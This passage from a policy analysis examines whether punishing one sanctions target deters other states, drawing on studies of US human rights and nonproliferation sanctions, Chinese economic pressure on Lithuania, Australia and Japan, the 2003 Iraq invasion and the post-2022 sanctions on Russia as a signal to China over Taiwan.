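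The chain-store model predicts this difference for a sender that others already expect to punish, which follows through mainly to avoid damaging its reputation. A government can also avoid that damage by not making the threat. Kleinberg similarly suggests that the most promising way to protect a reputation may be to avoid obvious bluffs.

Conditions in Washington could still produce Peterson's result even if targets learn nothing from earlier threats. A president facing a recession might drop one threat because the sanctions would put too many people out of work. The next target would also know about the recession and could resist for that reason alone.

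Governments also choose which threats to make, and their choices can distort the results in either direction. A sender that has just backed down may threaten only when it is determined to act. Those threats would succeed unusually often, so the data would understate the damage from backing down. A sender with a strong record may become confident enough to threaten very stubborn targets, whose resistance would hide the benefit of that record. But a cautious sender that threatens only weak targets would rarely meet resistance, and its success might be wrongly credited to its reputation.

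Data on threats also leave out the states that a sender's reputation affects most. If a government is sure that a violation will bring sanctions, it may not commit the violation, and the sender will have no reason to make a threat.

### Governments that watch others being punished

Researchers looking for such effects have to study states that the sender neither threatened nor punished. In *Taking the cue*, Peterson (2014) studied how governments that abused their citizens, through acts such as torture, political imprisonment and state killings, responded when the United States imposed human rights sanctions on another state. Using data from 1976 to 2000, he estimated how these sanctions changed the chance that an abusive government would alter its conduct at a given time. He found that the sanctions could lead a government to treat people better, or at least no worse, if it saw itself as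 similar enough to the sanctioned state.

This is close to the effect that defenders of exemplary punishment have in mind. However, a government that resembles the target may also come under direct pressure. If Washington sanctions one military regime, its diplomats may also be privately warning that regime's neighbours. A neighbour that releases prisoners could be reacting more to those warnings than to the sanctions on the other regime.

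Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, looked for the same kind of response and did not find it. He studied American sanctions from 1971 to 2000 and assumed that the target's regional neighbours would pay attention to them, as would other governments with poor human rights records when the sanctions concerned human rights. He measured whether these states changed their behaviour the following year.

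He looked at whether neighbours voted with the United States more often in the United Nations General Assembly and whether news reports showed less tension between them and Washington. For human rights abusers, he also used an index that runs from 0 for the worst treatment of citizens to 8 for the best. None of his five main models showed a significant effect. Each additional human rights sanction was associated with a change of 0.005 points on the index, with a margin of error of about 0.03. He also tried grouping states by alliance and by membership of international organizations, but found no effect there either.

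Venteicher thinks the United States probably sends such signals and that other governments notice them but may not act on them. Some governments might also grow more cautious while others grow more defiant, and the two reactions would cancel out in an average. The measures of behavior may also have been too crude, since a government can stop torturing prisoners without changing how it votes at the United Nations.

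He may also have missed some responses because of how he chose human rights abusers. He included a state only if it scored 3 or lower in at least ten years between 1981 and 2000. This rule excludes a government that mistreated people for seven years, saw a similar state punished and then reformed for good. It also excludes governments that considered abusing their citizens and decided not to. His estimate is therefore better evidence about persistent abusers than about all the states that sanctions might deter.

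Peterson and Venteicher may both be right if seeing another state sanctioned influences only governments that think they closely resemble the target. Venteicher's groups were broad, and many of their members may have thought the target's situation had nothing to do with theirs. Even if both are right, sanctions would influence far fewer governments than the claim that the whole world is watching implies.

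*Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* (2021) examines exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military purposes, in the years after the Cold War. It finds that other countries exported less of these goods to a target when it was under American sanctions that marked it as dangerous and made clear that selling it such goods would undermine American policy.

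The study argues that these exporters learned from sanctions what Washington wanted and saw that it could hurt those who ignored it. But some exporters may have acted because the conduct that alarmed Washington alarmed them too, or because they received a private request. The exporters were also changing how they dealt with the target, whereas general deterrence would require them to refrain from what the target had done. For example, a country might stop selling machine tools to a state sanctioned for building missiles and still build missiles itself.

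### Nuclear weapons programmes

Venteicher suggested that researchers look for signals in sanctions over nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller provides the best evidence that sanctions can deter states the sender has not punished. He argues that since the late 1970s, American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have discouraged other states from starting them.

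Both parts of the argument follow from how much a state depends on the United States for trade and protection. A government that depends heavily on the United States has a lot to lose from sanctions, so it does not start a programme if it expects them. A government that depends on it very little is more willing to start one and can bear the sanctions that follow. The sender therefore ends up imposing sanctions on the states they affect least.

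An invented example shows how this can make an effective policy look like a failure. Suppose ten states, six of which depend on the United States, start programmes when nobody expects sanctions. The United States then imposes sanctions on all ten. Five of the dependent states and one of the others give up, so the sanctions work in 60% of cases. Once states expect sanctions, the six dependent ones never start. The other four do, and again only one gives up. The success rate has fallen to 25%, although the number of new programmes has fallen from ten to four.

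Miller tested the argument with data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions. The results support it. He finds that only isolated, inward-looking regimes have pursued nuclear weapons since the late 1970s. Brown University's profile of his work, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple did afterwards. It adds that the more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain.

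The fall in new programmes is weak evidence by itself, because many things changed after 1980. The link with dependence is stronger evidence, because if nuclear weapons had simply become less attractive everywhere, isolated states should have lost interest in them too. But only about a dozen programmes began in the busiest 20 years, so a few decisions made for other reasons could alter the pattern.

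South Korea and Taiwan, which faced serious security threats and relied on American protection, show why dependence matters. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) finds that they and Japan went some way towards nuclear weapons even though the United States had promised to defend them. According to the Brown University profile, South Korea and Taiwan held off, even after starting, because they did not want to damage their ties with Washington.

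These cases also seem to contradict the claim that sanctions cannot stop a programme once it has begun. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller uses case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began. Such a state can change course once it recognises the risk. After the late 1970s, when the threat was well known, fewer dependent states would have underestimated it.

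South Korea and Taiwan are weaker evidence that states learn from the punishment of others. Washington pressured both directly, and each could see what it would lose if American support ended, so neither needed to know how the United States had treated other states.

### Other reasons for the decline

Four scholars review Miller's later book on the subject, *Stopping the Bomb*, in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019). They generally accept that American sanctions slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, notes that the book implies there would be far more than nine nuclear powers without them. The reviewers' main criticisms concern other developments at the time.

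Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. If the United States had let its friends build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same. Both would have lost influence over their allies without gaining an advantage, so they had reason to cooperate in stopping everyone. On this account, Moscow deserves some of the credit that Miller gives to American sanctions. But Soviet pressure should have worked best on states that depended on Moscow, and it does not easily explain why states that depended on Washington also didn't build nuclear weapons.

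In the mid-1970s, at about the same time as the American sanctions policy began, countries that exported nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of material that could help to build weapons. Julia Macdonald says that it is difficult to separate the effects of the two. Comparing states by their dependence on the United States does not solve this problem, because states that bought their reactors and fuel from America and its partners would also have suffered most from the new restrictions. They might have abstained from seeking weapons because they could not get the equipment.

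Washington also had some influence before it adopted its sanctions policy. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), a blog post about Miller's research, quotes him as saying that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia moved towards nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. American efforts helped stop all except India. The United States strengthened its policy after India's test in 1974, so at least some of its earlier success must have come from other kinds of pressure.

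### Laws and past conduct

According to the same post, the United States adopted "automatic sanctions policies" after India's test, so it is uncertain what other governments were responding to. They may have concluded that Washington would punish them because they saw it punish someone else, or because they read the law before it had punished anyone.

Miller thinks both mattered. He dates the credible threat to the late 1970s, when Congress had passed the legislation and the United States had begun to use sanctions regularly. Because the two came so close together, the timing of the decline cannot show which mattered more, though other evidence could help.

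| What to examine | If the law deters | If past punishment deters |
|---|---|---|
| When states begin to hold back | As soon as the law passes | After they have seen the sender punish someone |
| Conduct that the law does not cover | No change | Some change, if it seems similar |
| After a violation goes unpunished | Little change, if the law stays in force | More violations |

A law and a record of enforcing it can also support each other. A law may allow exceptions, or a later government may ignore or repeal it, so other states may not take it seriously until the sender has applied it at least once. After that, further punishments may do little more to convince them. Adolph and Wolfstetter's model gives another reason not to rely on a law alone.

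The difference affects how much harm a sender should accept to make an example of a violator. If most of the deterrence comes from the law itself, a government can get much of it by writing down the penalty in advance and keeping exceptions rare. It would still have to punish violations, but it would have less reason to seek out a violator or to choose a punishment that hurts its own country more than the one the law requires. Members of an AI agreement could write such penalties into it before anyone breaks it.

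### Whether American leverage is weakening

The success of American policy may have depended on conditions that can change, and Bell (2023) names two. American military and economic power, together with a strong civilian nuclear industry, gave other states a reason to comply. Political agreement at home also made American promises believable over a long period. If fewer countries depended on the United States, or if each new president reversed the last one's policies, the same sanctions would deter fewer states.

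Agreement at home has already weakened. In her introduction to the roundtable, Elizabeth Saunders asks whether Congress can stay as active against nuclear proliferation when the parties are so divided. She cites President Trump's decision to abandon the Iran nuclear deal, which showed how tempting it is for a president to break the other party's commitments.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States can no longer offer meaningful relief to countries that give up nuclear weapons programmes. It cites the sanctions that remained on Iraq and the 2003 invasion, which overthrew a government that had already dismantled its weapons of mass destruction. The United States also abandoned an agreement that had frozen North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. North Korea had secretly started enriching uranium by then, but CNAS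 says it did so only after the United States had failed to keep its own commitments under the agreement.

A lack of relief mainly affects states that have already started a nuclear programme. A state that has never started one faces no nuclear sanctions and can still avoid them by doing nothing. American sanctions may therefore have lost more of their power to end programmes than to prevent them. The exception would be a government that expects American hostility whatever it does, as Saddam Hussein's did, because a nuclear weapon might seem its only protection.

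### Limits of the data

Most of these studies cover no cases after 2000. Governments have imposed sanctions far more often since then, which could have changed how other states react. Frequent use may make threats more believable. It may also make each new case less noticeable, or encourage states to reduce their dependence on the sender before a dispute begins. Estimates based on cases from the 1970s through the 1990s cannot show which effect is largest.

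The studies are also mostly about the United States, which dominates Kleinberg's data and is the only sender that Venteicher, Peterson and Miller examined. Reputation might work differently for a smaller sender, whose threats fewer governments have reason to keep track of.

Kleinberg and Venteicher drew on the same collection of cases, which relies heavily on English-language news. Venteicher reports that about half of the information on how disputes ended is missing. Kleinberg left out the cases with unknown endings, so her scores cover only part of each sender's record. Governments announce sanctions but often drop threats quietly, so the missing cases probably include many retreats. If so, some senders backed down more often than their scores reflect. But foreign governments may also have missed these retreats, in which case the incomplete record would be closer than a full one to what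 they knew.

The collection also begins in 1971, so a government that imposed many sanctions in the 1950s and 1960s starts with the same score as one that had never imposed any. Washington's score at the time of the grain embargo therefore leaves out its sanctions from before 1971, even if they influenced how other states saw it.

Kleinberg calls her evidence "necessarily circumstantial", because a correlation cannot show that any official thought about the sender's past. She hoped that later researchers would look for direct evidence in the records of threatened governments. A memo in which a foreign minister advised giving in because Washington had recently punished another country would provide some of that evidence. The memo would be even more useful if it also discussed how much the punishment had cost the United States.

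None of the statistical studies measures whether sanctions that hurt the sender more have a greater effect on other states. Kleinberg scores a suspended aid payment and a ban on major exports equally, although she notes that cutting aid can cost the sender almost nothing. Venteicher also counts all sanctions alike. In the nuclear cases, much of the American threat was to withdraw military and economic support, which would have saved the United States money even if it weakened an ally. The best evidence of deterrence therefore comes partly from sanctions that were cheap for the sender, and it gives little support to the idea that a government gains more credibility by accepting heavier losses.

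## Punishing a weak violator to warn stronger ones

Exemplary punishment means punishing one violator mainly to influence others. Since heavier losses for the sender do not clearly deter other states more, a sender that wants to warn them could limit its losses by choosing a small violator. It would then give up little trade and have little retaliation to fear. Punishing a weak violator to warn stronger ones is commonly called "killing the chicken to scare the monkey," a Chinese saying that analysts quoted to Zhang.

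China usually picks small targets. *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (Reynolds and Goodman 2023) covers eight disputes since 2010 in which China put economic pressure on another government. In every case except Japan in 2010, the target's economy was at most 13% as large as China's, and Lithuania's was 0.4%.

Punishing a weak violator may not deter a stronger one, which can see that its own position is different. A great power that watches China punish Lithuania may conclude only that China punishes weak countries.

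### What a cheap punishment reveals

As Sechser explains in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a threat that does not hurt the sender is no evidence of resolve, and neither is a diplomatic protest. The same is true of a punishment that barely hurts the sender.

Suppose a sender is one of two kinds. The first is tough towards everyone. The second is tough towards small states, because punishing them does it little harm, but nearly always weak towards great powers. Suppose also, for illustration, that an observer initially sees a 30% chance that the sender is the first kind.

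| | Small violator (low cost) | Great power (high cost) |
|---|---|---|
| A sender that is tough towards everyone punishes | Always | Always |
| A sender that is tough only towards small states punishes | 9 times in 10 | 1 time in 10 |
| Belief that the sender is tough towards everyone, after it punishes | 32% | 81% |
| The same belief, after it lets the violation pass | 0% | 0% |

By Bayes' rule, after the sender punishes a small state, the observer's belief that it is the first kind of sender is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.32. After it punishes a great power, that belief is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81. The sender would have to punish 22 small states in a row to change the observer's mind as much as punishing one great power would. If the second kind of sender always punished small states, punishing them would not change the observer's mind at all.

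A sender that punishes a small state but spares a great power for the same violation shows that it is not tough on everyone, as in the earlier example of a rival and an ally.

Some evidence on whether threats work better when carrying them out would hurt the sender comes from studies of military force. Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* argues that the United States has made war so easy on itself that its threats no longer show determination. She finds that 55% of its threats succeeded during the Cold War, when using force was harder on the country, and 25% afterwards. Sechser objects that this comparison rests on 19 cases and that three of the Cold War successes are doubtful. Without those three, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later rate.

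He adds that the United States' efforts to avoid losses confirmed its adversaries' doubts that it would fight a long ground war. A sender that seeks out a small violator to punish could make the same mistake by showing how little it is prepared to lose.

### What a cheap punishment can still achieve

Punishing a small state can deter others without changing their view of the sender's resolve, because governments that hoped to violate in secret learn that the sender can detect violations. Suppose the punishment raises a great power's estimate of the chance of detection from 20% to 80%. With the figures in the table, its overall chance of being punished rises from about 7% to 31%, almost entirely because of detection. That is still below the one-half needed to deter it under the payoffs used earlier, but it could deter a state with less to gain.

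The punishment can also show that the sender's legal system for enforcing sanctions works. Other states may doubt that its customs officers and licensing offices can stop the trade, or that its own companies will obey. China's informal methods do little to dispel these doubts. According to Reynolds and Goodman, Lithuanian laser firms reported that major Chinese universities were still ordering their equipment during the supposed embargo.

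Punishing one small state gives other small states direct evidence of how the sender would treat them. Punishing them would hurt the sender just as little, so they have no reason to think it would hesitate. If most potential violators are small, a sender may get most of the deterrence it wants this way.

Finally, sparing a small violator would be very damaging. In the table, punishing it raises the observer's belief by only two percentage points, but letting it go reduces the belief from 30% to zero. The table also leaves out the possibility that the observer might suspect the sender of punishing nobody, in which case small states would start to violate too. Reynolds and Goodman similarly suggest that China has more need to show resolve against small countries, because giving way to them would make it look weak. A sender may therefore be right to punish a small violator even though this barely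 impresses a large one.

### Four targets of Chinese pressure

China seems to have third parties in mind when it imposes sanctions. *Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese sanctions from 1990 to 2023, argues that China imposes them without warning partly to signal to third parties that might challenge it later. Gong (2026), in *China's Use of Economic Punishment*, calls third parties the primary audience.

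| Target | What it did | How China limited its own losses | Whether the target yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, from 2016 | Agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system | Spared most of the parts and materials it buys from Korean firms | Partly |
| Australia, from 2020 | Called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 | Kept buying iron ore | No |
| Lithuania, from 2021 | Let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese" | Had very little trade to lose | No |
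| Japan, from 2025 | Its prime minister said a crisis over Taiwan could justify using force | Restricted minerals that others can hardly get elsewhere | Not in the first year |

China discouraged tourism to South Korea and closed nearly all of the Korean company Lotte's supermarkets in China, officially over fire safety. Reynolds and Goodman put Lotte's losses at $1.78 billion. But South Korea's exports to China rose by about 14% in 2017, because China did not restrict the intermediate goods that its own factories needed. South Korea kept the missile system, but in October 2017 it promised not to expand the system, join the American missile defence network or form a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. A later president played down these promises.

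China restricted Australian beef, barley, wine, coal and other goods. Sales of these goods to China fell by about $4 billion in a year, but the Australian treasury estimated that exporters made up $3.3 billion of this in other markets. China never restricted iron ore, and Australia supplied more than 60% of its iron ore imports. It reportedly kept blocking Australian coal in late 2020 while rationing energy at home, which is the clearest sign in these cases that it would accept some harm to itself. Australia did not withdraw its call for an inquiry, and in 2021 it joined a new security pact with the United States and Britain.

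Lithuania suffered the most complete embargo of the three. Before the office opened, China stopped issuing permits for Lithuanian food imports and pressed foreign investors in Lithuania to lobby against the plan. After it opened, Lithuania vanished from the list of countries in China's customs database, and some German firms that used Lithuanian components reported that China had blocked their goods too. Punishing Lithuania did almost no harm to China's trade but some harm to its political standing in Europe, because Lithuania belongs to the European Union. Reynolds and Goodman report that European views of China hardened and that the EU hurried to create an instrument for retaliating against economic coercion.

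Japan is a much larger target, so its punishment should be more informative. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a crisis over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japan to use force to defend another country. According to ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026), China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan, again stopped importing Japanese seafood and banned exports of dual-use goods to a list of Japanese companies. Takaichi won an election in a landslide the following February.

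China's export restrictions have hurt Japan. Johnson and Yoshida (2026), in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations*, report that China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell 98% in the first nine months of 2026, from 887 tonnes to 18. Exports of two other materials used in high-performance magnets have almost stopped. According to *1 Year On, China Maintains Hard-Line Stance against Japan* (2026), China still refused to hold government-to-government talks a year after Takaichi's remarks, although it had softened in some ways. CNA's *Decoding Japan PM Takaichi's 'important neighbour' message to China* (2026) cites experts who thought both sides were cautiously exploring better relations.

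These measures show more resolve than the ban on Philippine bananas did, but perhaps not much more. A few hundred tonnes of a mineral is a small sale for China, and Japanese firms cannot get enough of it elsewhere. The firms are not leaving China in protest, either. In an October survey that Johnson and Yoshida cite, 49% planned to keep their operations there unchanged, up from 39% a year earlier.

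### How much China is willing to lose

Gong argues that China knowingly accepts economic losses, including a smaller share of foreign markets, in return for clearer deterrence. Reynolds and Goodman, by contrast, found that in their eight cases China avoided costs and sometimes dropped measures that had become too expensive. Van Hoeymissen (2025), in *Shadowboxing*, adds that informal restrictions let China pressure others while staying connected to the world economy.

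The two views are more compatible than they seem. Gong explains that Beijing thinks rich countries were already reducing their dependence on China and that Western opinion is already hostile. If so, China expects to suffer most of these losses whether or not it punishes anyone, and its willingness to accept them is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice in a dispute with a great power.

China's past disputes with the United States are better evidence of how it would treat a stronger violator than its treatment of Lithuania. When the United States sold weapons to Taiwan in 2010, 2015, 2019 and 2020, China threatened sanctions against the American companies involved but did not follow through, according to *Just Do It*. A sender that is tough only towards small states would behave this way. The record may be out of date, because China's control of about 91% of the world's capacity for refining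 rare earths now lets it hurt even a great power at fairly low cost. Gong describes this control as a trump card in China's trade war with the United States.

### Whether other governments held back

The targets' refusal to yield would matter little if punishing them had made other governments more careful. Writing in The Hill, Goodman and Reynolds accept that this may have happened but say that it is hard to measure and that the defiance of Australia and Lithuania counts against it. In the informed opinion of experts on a panel described in Small Wars Journal's *How should we combat China's economic coercion?* (2026), Chinese pressure makes governments afraid and leads them to censor themselves, but this opinion is not a test of the claim.

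The order of events suggests that China's punishments have not reliably deterred later violations. Lithuania accepted the Taiwanese office while China was still blocking Australian goods. Takaichi spoke four years after China had punished Lithuania over Taiwan, and 15 years after it had restricted rare-earth exports to Japan. Mongolia is the only target in the eight cases that mostly gave in. In 2016 it apologised for a visit by the Dalai Lama and promised not to invite him again. But China had closed the Mongolian border for two days over a visit in 2002, and that did not prevent the later visit.

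But like the data on threats, this list leaves out governments that held back, such as any that considered a "Taiwanese" office in 2022 but dropped the idea after seeing what happened to Lithuania. Researchers could look for such decisions by comparing governments that had been considering closer ties with Taiwan before 2021 and checking whether those that sold most to China were the most likely to stop. Without such a comparison, the four cases are good evidence that China wants to deter observers but very little evidence that it succeeds.

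### The invasion of Iraq as a demonstration

A sender could answer the costly-signal objection by choosing a stronger target and accepting a heavier loss. Butt (2019) argues in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* that the American government did this. In his account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged the United States' standing as the dominant power, and it invaded Iraq mainly to show the rest of the world that defying it was dangerous. War harms both sides far more than sanctions do, so the case shows how far exemplary punishment can go.

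Butt argues that defeating Afghanistan could not have had the same effect because Afghanistan was too weak. Some officials thought so at the time. A week after the attacks, Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, warned in a memo that striking only the smallest state sponsor of the terrorists might look weak. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld proposed to President George W. Bush that the United States aim for new regimes in Afghanistan and one or two other states, partly to change policies elsewhere. These private papers refer to observers much more plainly than the memorandum on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did.

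Other evidence in the article fits less well. An intelligence official told Butt that Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney believed in attacking some small country every ten years or so. Iraq may have appealed to them because it looked formidable but they expected to beat it easily. If so, they expected to send the signal with less sacrifice than the war turned out to require.

The argument is also contested. Rovner (2019), in *Article Review Forum 110*, introduces two reviewers who find it plausible but not fully convincing. Richard Hanania says it lacks conclusive evidence, and Jeremy Pressman says it neglects domestic politics. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes scholars of the war as divided mainly over whether security or hegemony explains it. Even if Butt is right that leaders acted on the belief that a reputation for toughness deters others, he leaves open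 whether it does.

### The lesson for weak states

If Butt is right, Iraq could have done nothing to avoid the invasion. From January 2003 it gave United Nations inspectors the access they wanted, and the United States invaded anyway. Butt compares such a target to a prisoner who was merely "in the wrong place at the wrong time" when a bully beat him up in front of the others. If so, other states have less reason to comply, since compliance may not spare them.

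Punishing only weak violators causes a milder version of the same problem. The weak state did break the rule, but everyone can see that stronger states broke it and went unpunished. In 1992 China closed the French consulate in Guangzhou and excluded French firms from contracts because France had supplied frigates to Taiwan. Reynolds and Goodman point out that the United States had armed Taiwan more often and on a larger scale without similar punishment. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the American House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China restricted imports from Taiwan and did little to the United States.

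Small states may come to resent such treatment and conclude that the sender chooses whom to punish by their power, not their conduct. They would then have more reason to become powerful, or to find a powerful protector, than to obey the rule. The EU's instrument against coercion offers its smaller members such protection. Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade* describes a book by Victor Cha and colleagues that has collected more than 600 cases of Chinese economic pressure on states, companies and individuals. The book proposes that the targets threaten retaliation together. If they did, the sender could no longer punish even a small violator with little harm to itself.

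## Sanctions on Russia after 2022 as a signal to China over Taiwan

China has mostly punished smaller states, at little loss to itself. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners imposed sanctions on a much stronger target, a nuclear power that supplied much of Europe's energy. Some members of this coalition lost a good deal as a result. Of the countries watching, the coalition most wanted to impress China, which claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force.

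### What leaders wanted Beijing to conclude

Several leaders said they had China in mind. In April 2022 a member of Congress asked Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen whether the United States would use sanctions if China moved against Taiwan. She said it would, and that nobody should doubt its "ability and resolve to do the same in other situations". Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida warned in June that "Ukraine today may be East Asia tomorrow".

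President Joe Biden went furthest, arguing in Tokyo in May 2022 that Russia had to face long-term consequences. He asked "what signal does that send to China" about the cost of trying to take Taiwan by force if the sanctions ended once Russia and Ukraine had come to terms. This is better evidence of a concern for reputation than Yellen's answer, because Biden was defending sanctions at a point when they could no longer help stop the war.

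While the war lasted, governments had plenty of reasons to sanction Russia besides sending a signal to China. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, describe the measures as an attempt to deter the invasion and later to punish Moscow for it. European officials usually cite the effect on Russia's army. When the EU added about 1,600 people and organizations to its list in October 2026, its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that this would make it harder, slower and more expensive for Russia to produce weapons, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026). These governments would probably have imposed most of the same sanctions even without any concern about Taiwan.

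### What the senders gave up

The Dutch think tank Clingendael counts four measures among the most damaging to Russia: freezing about €300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cutting its banks off from SWIFT (the messaging system for international payments), restricting exports of dual-use goods, and trying to reduce its income from oil and gas.

Freezing reserves directly cost the senders less than losing trade did. EU exports to Russia fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, although Russia had bought only about 4% of the EU's exports outside the bloc. A *Financial Times* survey of company accounts in August 2023 found that European firms had lost at least €100 billion on their Russian businesses. Some of those losses occurred because Moscow seized several of the firms' subsidiaries.

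Energy is the largest cost and the hardest to attribute to the sanctions. EU governments set aside roughly €650 billion between September 2021 and early 2023 to protect households and companies from high energy prices, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. But prices had started rising before the invasion, and Russia cut off most of the gas, so this figure greatly overstates what the sanctions cost. It does show how much hardship Europe was willing to accept while it opposed Russia.

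The senders also protected themselves where sanctions would have hurt them most. At first the EU left Sberbank and Gazprombank connected to SWIFT because they handled payments for energy. It did not ban seaborne Russian crude until December 2022, and it did not ban oil or gas that came by pipeline. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, set a price cap on Russian oil meant to keep it flowing to other buyers.

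An observer in Beijing could have taken these exemptions as proof that the West avoids economic pain. But some of them were arguably reasonable, because a sudden loss of Russian oil would have raised the world price, and Russia might have earned as much while selling less.

The United States and the EU were slow to act against Chinese companies that helped Russia. The United States restricted a few in 2022, but the EU did not list any firm from mainland China until February 2024, two years into the war. In December 2023 Washington threatened to punish foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese banks soon delayed or refused Russian payments, which makes it harder to excuse not acting earlier. Sabatini and Isard report that since January 2025 the Trump administration has stalled on updating its enforcement against third parties.

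Most of what happened to Russia is less relevant to China than how the same senders behaved when the next step would have harmed their trade with China.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese leaders' instructions to their own officials are better evidence of whether sanctions worry them than their public condemnations of unilateral sanctions, which they would make either way. According to LSE (2022), a blog of the London School of Economics, they ordered senior Communist Party officials to reduce their personal exposure to possible Western sanctions and had the economy stress-tested. Senior leaders also increasingly mention the risk of Western sanctions, according to a 2024 study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

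The Japan Times (2023) describes a review of more than 200 Chinese-language policy papers and articles on the subject published since the invasion. Researchers with government ties proposed that in a war over Taiwan China should build a global network of companies already under American sanctions, seize American assets in China and issue bonds denominated in gold. They assume that Washington would impose sanctions, and ask how China could survive them.

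Chinese researchers disagree about how well Russia has coped with sanctions. In a collection translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Xu Poling of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences tries to explain why Russia has been relatively resilient. Another researcher whom CSIS translated argues that the harsher sanctions may cause Russia long-term economic trouble despite its preparations.

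According to Foreign Affairs (2024), Chinese experts disagreed from the start about how to interpret the Western response, although most feared that the war would realign the international order. For *China and Ukraine*, Bachulska and Leonard (2023) interviewed Chinese thinkers, most of whom believed that Washington had failed to rally many countries beyond its usual allies. Bachulska and Leonard conclude that Western support for Ukraine had "neither deterred nor encouraged" an invasion of Taiwan.

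This is the most direct evidence available on Biden's claim, and it suggests he was wrong. But it reflects only the opinions of intellectuals a year into the war. Chinese scholars tend to keep to the official line when they publish or talk to foreigners, and few of them would know what Xi Jinping, China's leader, has decided about Taiwan.

### What China has done

Behaviour is harder to fake, and China has clearly been making itself less vulnerable to sanctions. But much of this work began before 2022, so the sanctions on Russia can have caused only part of it.

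| Area | Before the invasion | Since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Holdings of American government bonds had been falling slowly for years | They fell from over $1 trillion to about $760 billion by the end of 2024, and the central bank bought gold |
| Payments | China opened its own system for cross-border payments in its currency, the renminbi, in 2015 | More trade with Russia and others moved into renminbi |
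| Stockpiles | The state already held large reserves of oil and grain | It added more oil |
| Law | A 2021 law allowed retaliation against foreign sanctions | Further rules widened the government's powers |
| Critical minerals | China restricted rare earths to Japan in 2010 | It required licences for gallium and germanium from 2023 and for several rare earths from 2025 |

The bond figures are uncertain because China may hold some of its bonds through banks in other countries. China imposed the mineral controls mainly in response to American tariffs and limits on computer chips, so they would probably exist even if Russia had never invaded Ukraine. According to CSIS, Zhang Wenzong, an expert at a think tank linked to China's security services, was already arguing in 2016 that China had to become more resilient to withstand American pressure.

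The Trumpet's *China Studying Russia in Preparation for Taiwan Conflict* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that China set up a group soon after the invasion of Ukraine to study the sanctions on Russia, and that Chinese officials often visit Russia's central bank and finance ministry to learn from them. China probably wouldn't do this if it thought sanctions over Taiwan were unlikely.

China has also been careful about breaking the sanctions on Russia. According to a *Foreign Affairs* article reposted by Almendron, in the first year China generally refused to sell Russia arms or help it evade sanctions, because access to world markets mattered more. China still bought discounted Russian oil, and trade between the two countries grew by 34% in 2022 to a record $190 billion. American threats thus influenced China where it had a lot to lose and little to gain, but we can infer almost nothing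 from this about an issue as important to China as Taiwan.

### Believing the threat and preparing for it

The speed and unity of the coalition that sanctioned Russia may have impressed Beijing. Beijing may also have learned from Russia how a large economy can survive sanctions. China's preparations fit both readings, though people usually present the two as opposites. China is preparing because it believes the threat of sanctions, and its preparations give it less reason to fear them.

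Whether the sanctions on Russia deter China then depends on which effect is larger. Let *v* be the chance that the senders impose severe sanctions if China attacks, and *h* the harm those sanctions would do to China, so that the expected harm is *v* × *h*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before 2022 Beijing put *v* at 0.5 and *h* at 10, for an expected harm of 5. If the Russian case raised *v* to 0.8 but taught China how to reduce *h* to 6, the expected harm would fall to 4.8, and deterrence would be slightly weaker even though the senders' reputation had improved.

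In Gates Forum's *Sanctions and the Symphony of Power* (2024), a collection of conference papers, the political scientist Daniel McDowell argues that Moscow responded to the sanctions imposed from 2014 by reducing its exposure to the dollar. By the time Vladimir Putin was deciding whether to invade Ukraine, the threat of more sanctions had lost much of its force. China has been able to learn from Russia's losses without having to suffer similar sanctions first.

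China can follow Russia's example only up to a point. It exports far more than Russia does, mostly manufactured goods that rich countries could in time buy elsewhere or do without, and it imports much of its oil. According to the 2024 Atlantic Council study, China's renminbi networks should give it more ways to soften sanctions. That would not make it immune to them.

### What it would cost to do the same to China

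In *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis*, Vest and Kratz examine what the G7 could do if a crisis over Taiwan became much worse without turning into a full war. The options range from sanctions on individual leaders and industries to sanctions on China's financial system. The Atlantic Council (2023), which published the study with the research firm Rhodium Group, estimated that severe sanctions could disrupt over $3 trillion in trade and financial flows.

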